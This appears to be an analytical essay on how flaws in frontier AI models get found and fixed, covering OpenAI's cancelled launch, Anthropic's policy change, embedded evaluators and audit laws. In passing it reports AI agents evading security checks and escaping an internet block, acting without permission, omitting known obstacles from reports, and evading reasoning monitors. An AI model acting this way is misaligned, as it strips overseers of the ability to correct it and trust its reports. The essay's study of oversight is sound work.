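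Deliberate concealment is a different problem, because the model can lower the chance that anyone notices. Kokotajlo divides alignment failures into those that lead a system to try to stop people from noticing and fixing them, and those that don't. He thinks even one failure of the first kind could be catastrophic once AI is more capable than people and has wide access to a company's systems. METR has already judged a small rogue deployment plausible.

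The OpenAI model made little effort to hide what it was doing. When it evaded a security check, it said so to the user and in its private reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in his newsletter thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing access and publishing its account, but pointed out that a model might also escape for reasons it doesn't announce, and nobody would find out. He thinks most of OpenAI's changes catch bad behaviour without removing the model's tendency to attempt it. OpenAI did train the model to remember its instructions, but Mowshowitz doubts that forgetting them was the main cause of the behaviour.

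He also warns that correcting a model each time somebody catches it misbehaving may teach it to hide. Even if the model didn't learn this, heavy use could mislead a company. Suppose a model has 90 visible flaws and ten hidden ones, and each round of use and repair removes 90% of the visible flaws but only 10% of the hidden ones. After two rounds, about one visible flaw and eight hidden ones would remain. Staff would see 99% fewer problems and might conclude that the model was almost fixed.

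Ordinary customers would do no better, because they usually can't see a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld that reasoning from their AI judge, its errors became about three times larger in cases where a model hid its uncertainty. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that future models could leave out important steps or learn to disguise their intentions, so reading the reasoning may stop working too. A company would then have to look inside the model or study how training had changed it. Both depend on how many skilled people have full access to the model. Kokotajlo describes a shortage of such people, and more coders or a million new customers would do little to relieve it.

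## Who can make a developer act on a finding

Finding a flaw improves a model only if the developer fixes it. Someone has to report the flaw, the people in charge have to decide to act, and engineers have to find a repair that works.

The formula for discovery covers noticing and reporting. If *d* is the chance that the developer decides to fix a flaw it knows about, and *f* is the chance that the repair works, then:

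chance of repair = [1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*] × *d* × *f*

Suppose a developer acts on half the flaws it learns of, and 80% of its fixes work. It will successfully fix at most 40% of the model's flaws, however many people use the model. If it already learns of 95% of the flaws, a hundred times more use would raise the share it successfully fixes from 38% to about 40%. Acting on every flaw it learns of would raise that share to 76%.

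Scale helps most with noticing problems. Independence can help with reporting them, because outsiders don't risk their jobs by speaking up. It can also help with deciding what to do about them, if outsiders can publish what they find or refuse to approve a release. Neither helps much with fixing them, since usually only the developer can retrain the model, though outsiders can check the result.

The formula treats *d* as fixed, but complaints can change it. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its own testers' doubts, then withdrew it after a public outcry. Large numbers of users can make a flaw too embarrassing or expensive to leave unfixed, but a closed project has no customers to apply that pressure.

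A small outside team can also prompt a quick fix. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, received OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. SecureBio sent OpenAI its first findings on 30 October. A week later OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test, and it released the model on 17 November.

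OpenAI probably had little reason to resist this repair. The full product's safeguards had blocked the requests, so the flaw was in a second line of defence, and fixing it delayed the launch little, if at all. A finding that threatens the launch is a harder test of whether a company will act.

### OpenAI cancels a launch

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it on 28 September, the day before its developer conference. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. OpenAI's staff found the problem, reported it, and persuaded the company to give up a launch it wanted, so a developer can do all of this without an outsider forcing it to.

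Repairing the model was harder. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved on "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. But it also carried on without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe. Training a model to keep going when it meets obstacles may also teach it to ignore limits. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the right balance remains difficult to find. Independent reviewers might disagree with OpenAI about where that balance lies, but OpenAI would still face the trade-off.

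OpenAI also acted on an internal alarm that month. On 20 September, an agent in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

Both decisions came after months of public scrutiny over the attack on Hugging Face, so they don't show what OpenAI would have done without it. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was also about a release, and Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). A closed project never has to clear that bar, so it could find the same flaws and keep using the model in-house while it looked for a fix.

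Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra along with a safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, so OpenAI had apparently undone at least some of the damage. But the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, a fault similar to one that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

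OpenAI knew about this fault, disclosed it and released the model anyway. The fault may have been much milder this time, but OpenAI itself decided whether it was mild enough. The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its private reasoning. If that trend continues, OpenAI's future decisions will rest on less reliable evidence.

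### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

A company can promise to stop if it finds a serious enough problem. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards that its models need as they become more capable. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes an early version, which said that Anthropic might need research breakthroughs to produce positive evidence that a model was safe. Anthropic took this to imply a commitment to pause if its models' abilities advanced faster than that evidence. By September 2025, the policy also let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it.

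In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument for this change is serious. If a cautious developer stops alone, a less cautious one may take the lead, and the public may be no safer. But a company loses the most by pausing when its rivals are close behind, so this exception weakens the promise most when the company is most tempted to continue.

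Competition is more likely to discourage a repair when customers won't notice it and it would delay the next model. The change doesn't show that competition makes companies worse at fixing flaws in general, or that Anthropic had found a flaw that called for a pause and ignored it.

Because Anthropic publishes its policy, outsiders could see the change and object to it. A closed project could drop a similar promise without outsiders knowing.

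### Scrutiny without a public release

A closed project could let in some outsiders without offering its models to everyone. Kokotajlo proposes giving thousands of researchers access, and Hastings-Woodhouse describes oversight bodies for a secret government project. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun bringing in embedded evaluators, who work inside a company but for another organisation.

| Arrangement | Independence | Scale | Cost in secrecy and security |
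|---|---|---|---|
| Access for thousands of researchers | Different employers and more varied assumptions, but the company grants the access | Many examiners, little ordinary use | High: thousands of people learn what the models can do |
| Government oversight bodies | Separate from the teams that build the models, but part of the same government | Only the project's own use | Low: everyone involved can have a security clearance |
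| Embedded evaluators | Another employer and some freedom to publish, but they need an invitation | Few examiners, who may see records of many internal uses | Moderate: a few outsiders see a great deal |

### Ten thousand researchers

Kokotajlo wants the heads of AI companies to promise publicly not to develop AGI in secret. In his plan for the AI Futures Project, a company whose models reached a set score on certain tests would start publishing its best internal results. It would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers heavily monitored access to every model it still used in-house, so they could look for flaws and study alignment.

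The company would publish a safety case, a document explaining why it believes its work doesn't endanger the public, and keep it up to date. Anyone could comment on it, and employees could criticise it online without asking permission. This would make it easier for staff to report a problem their managers had dismissed.

Ten thousand researchers would have more varied skills than a company's safety team. But they would mostly be testing the model, so they wouldn't reproduce what happens when millions of people rely on it for advice or companionship. Kokotajlo proposes access through an API, which lets people send questions to a model without getting a copy of it. Unless the company offered more access, the researchers probably couldn't read the model's private reasoning or search its training data.

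Giving more people access also makes leaks more likely, for the same reason that it makes discovery more likely. If each person has a one in a thousand chance of leaking something important in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 0.6% with six people and over 99.9% with ten thousand. Monitored access would prevent them from obtaining the model itself, but they could still reveal what it can do or use its answers to train an imitation.

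Kokotajlo accepts that hostile groups would learn some things sooner, but thinks companies and governments exaggerate this downside. He expects the Chinese government to get most of this information by spying anyway, and doubts that a safety case would help a rival move faster. He used to oppose openness because he thought it would intensify the race. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals would race about as hard as they could either way.

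His argument depends heavily on that conclusion. If news of a breakthrough made rivals speed up, openness could add to the pressure on companies to abandon promises to pause. The published safety case would give critics something specific to attack, but the company could still reject their criticism.

### A board that can refuse

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress create a board of civilian technical experts that could refuse some requests from a government AGI project. The project would need the board's approval to train a large model at a new level of computing power or to use a new model for certain kinds of research. She asks how to make such a project safer if it exists, and doesn't argue for or against having one.

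At each checkpoint, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, and they could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. The checkpoints would come before and after the first stage of training, before internal deployment, and before the model received access to new systems or data. For a closed project, the checkpoint before internal deployment is the most important, because it replaces the release decision that other companies face.

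The supermajority is important too, because it lets a minority block a project that would pass a simple majority vote. If a five-member board needed two-thirds approval, two sceptics could stop the project. A supermajority rule also produces more false alarms.

Staff would also have more power than OpenAI's GPT-4o testers had. Anyone on a technical team could halt a training run, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production. She acknowledges that someone could use this power to sabotage the project. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could remain anonymous by having a representative argue their case before a panel.

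Two further groups would check the project's work. An internal audit team would look for weaknesses in its safety methods, perhaps under a special inspector general, a type of official the US government has appointed before to oversee particular programmes. A separate risk team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint, but would not decide whether to continue. Hastings-Woodhouse worries that people who have to weigh risk against competition with another country may start to underestimate the risk.

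Under this plan, the board would have much more power over decisions than independence from the project's assumptions. It could include people from groups such as METR, but they would be joining a project whose government wanted to build AGI before its adversaries did. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a single national project could set its own limits without worrying about rival companies. But rival countries would still put pressure on it.

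A board also can't refuse permission because of a flaw that nobody has noticed. It would rely on safety cases written by the technical teams, and Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody yet knows how to write a complete one for models much more advanced than today's. She expects that the project would probably have to pause if the board applied its rules strictly, but voting rules can't determine whether a government would accept a pause.

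### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such a test also gives little evidence of whether a company's monitors work or how staff respond to a warning.

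Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes the arrangement Anthropic announced in October. Six METR employees have desks at the company, use its equipment, and have roughly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only information in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the company has removed too much.

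The evaluators generally can't see customer data, legally privileged conversations, or the models' design. Without customer data, they can't search the public's conversations for flaws that Anthropic's own analysis missed. A closed project has no such conversations, so embedded evaluators there might see a larger share of what its models do.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He also questions Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners, since large banks have whole teams of them and decades of experience with the process. The comparison also falls short because bank examiners work for a regulator that can punish the bank. METR can publish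 a warning, but Anthropic decides what to do about it. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

Embedded evaluators also differ in how independent they are. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. But it pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and the two already have a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators said in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may be large enough not to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it could still lose a valuable partner by writing a harsh report.

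Even a fully independent evaluator needs employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says his former colleagues are afraid to speak (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026, a CNBC article reposted by Formosa Deportiva). Whatever the reason for the dismissals, that fear could make staff less likely to tell an evaluator where to look.

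### What the law requires

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, even though the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. California and New York also regulate these companies, but neither requires an independent audit, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

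Starting in 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year and provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs. To protect its secrets, the company can make the auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking. It must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

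The Illinois law bans the company and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor. In the Gujarat trial, auditors became more honest after the plants could no longer choose or pay them and someone else began rechecking their readings. The Illinois law includes neither random assignment of auditors nor routine rechecks.

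The auditor's task is also narrow. Each developer writes its own framework for managing catastrophic risks, covering topics set by the law, and the auditor reports on whether the developer has met the law's requirements, including following that framework. If the framework overlooks a danger, the developer could pass the audit without testing for it. The auditor can recommend better procedures but can't block a release. The audit rule covers only companies with revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one are small for them.

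That revenue threshold could exempt some closed projects. A secretive company funded by investors might sell too little to reach it, though one that belonged to a large technology group would still be covered. Developers above the threshold must assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and regularly send summaries to the state, which keeps them confidential. The law also protects safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. It doesn't protect staff who contact outside evaluators.

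The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closer to requiring a search for flaws. Companies that sign it agree to have independent external evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to the public. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been assessed, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Signing is voluntary, but gives companies a way to show they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The Act's rules for these models apply when a company puts a model on the European market, so they may not cover one kept in-house.

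The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary too. Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies agreed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. On 16 November, OpenAI signed contracts with four outside assessors and said this fulfilled its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks OpenAI's claim is plausible. But he points out that the contracts don't provide the employee-level access that Altman had promised 17 days before the accord, and that OpenAI's announcement didn't mention that promise.
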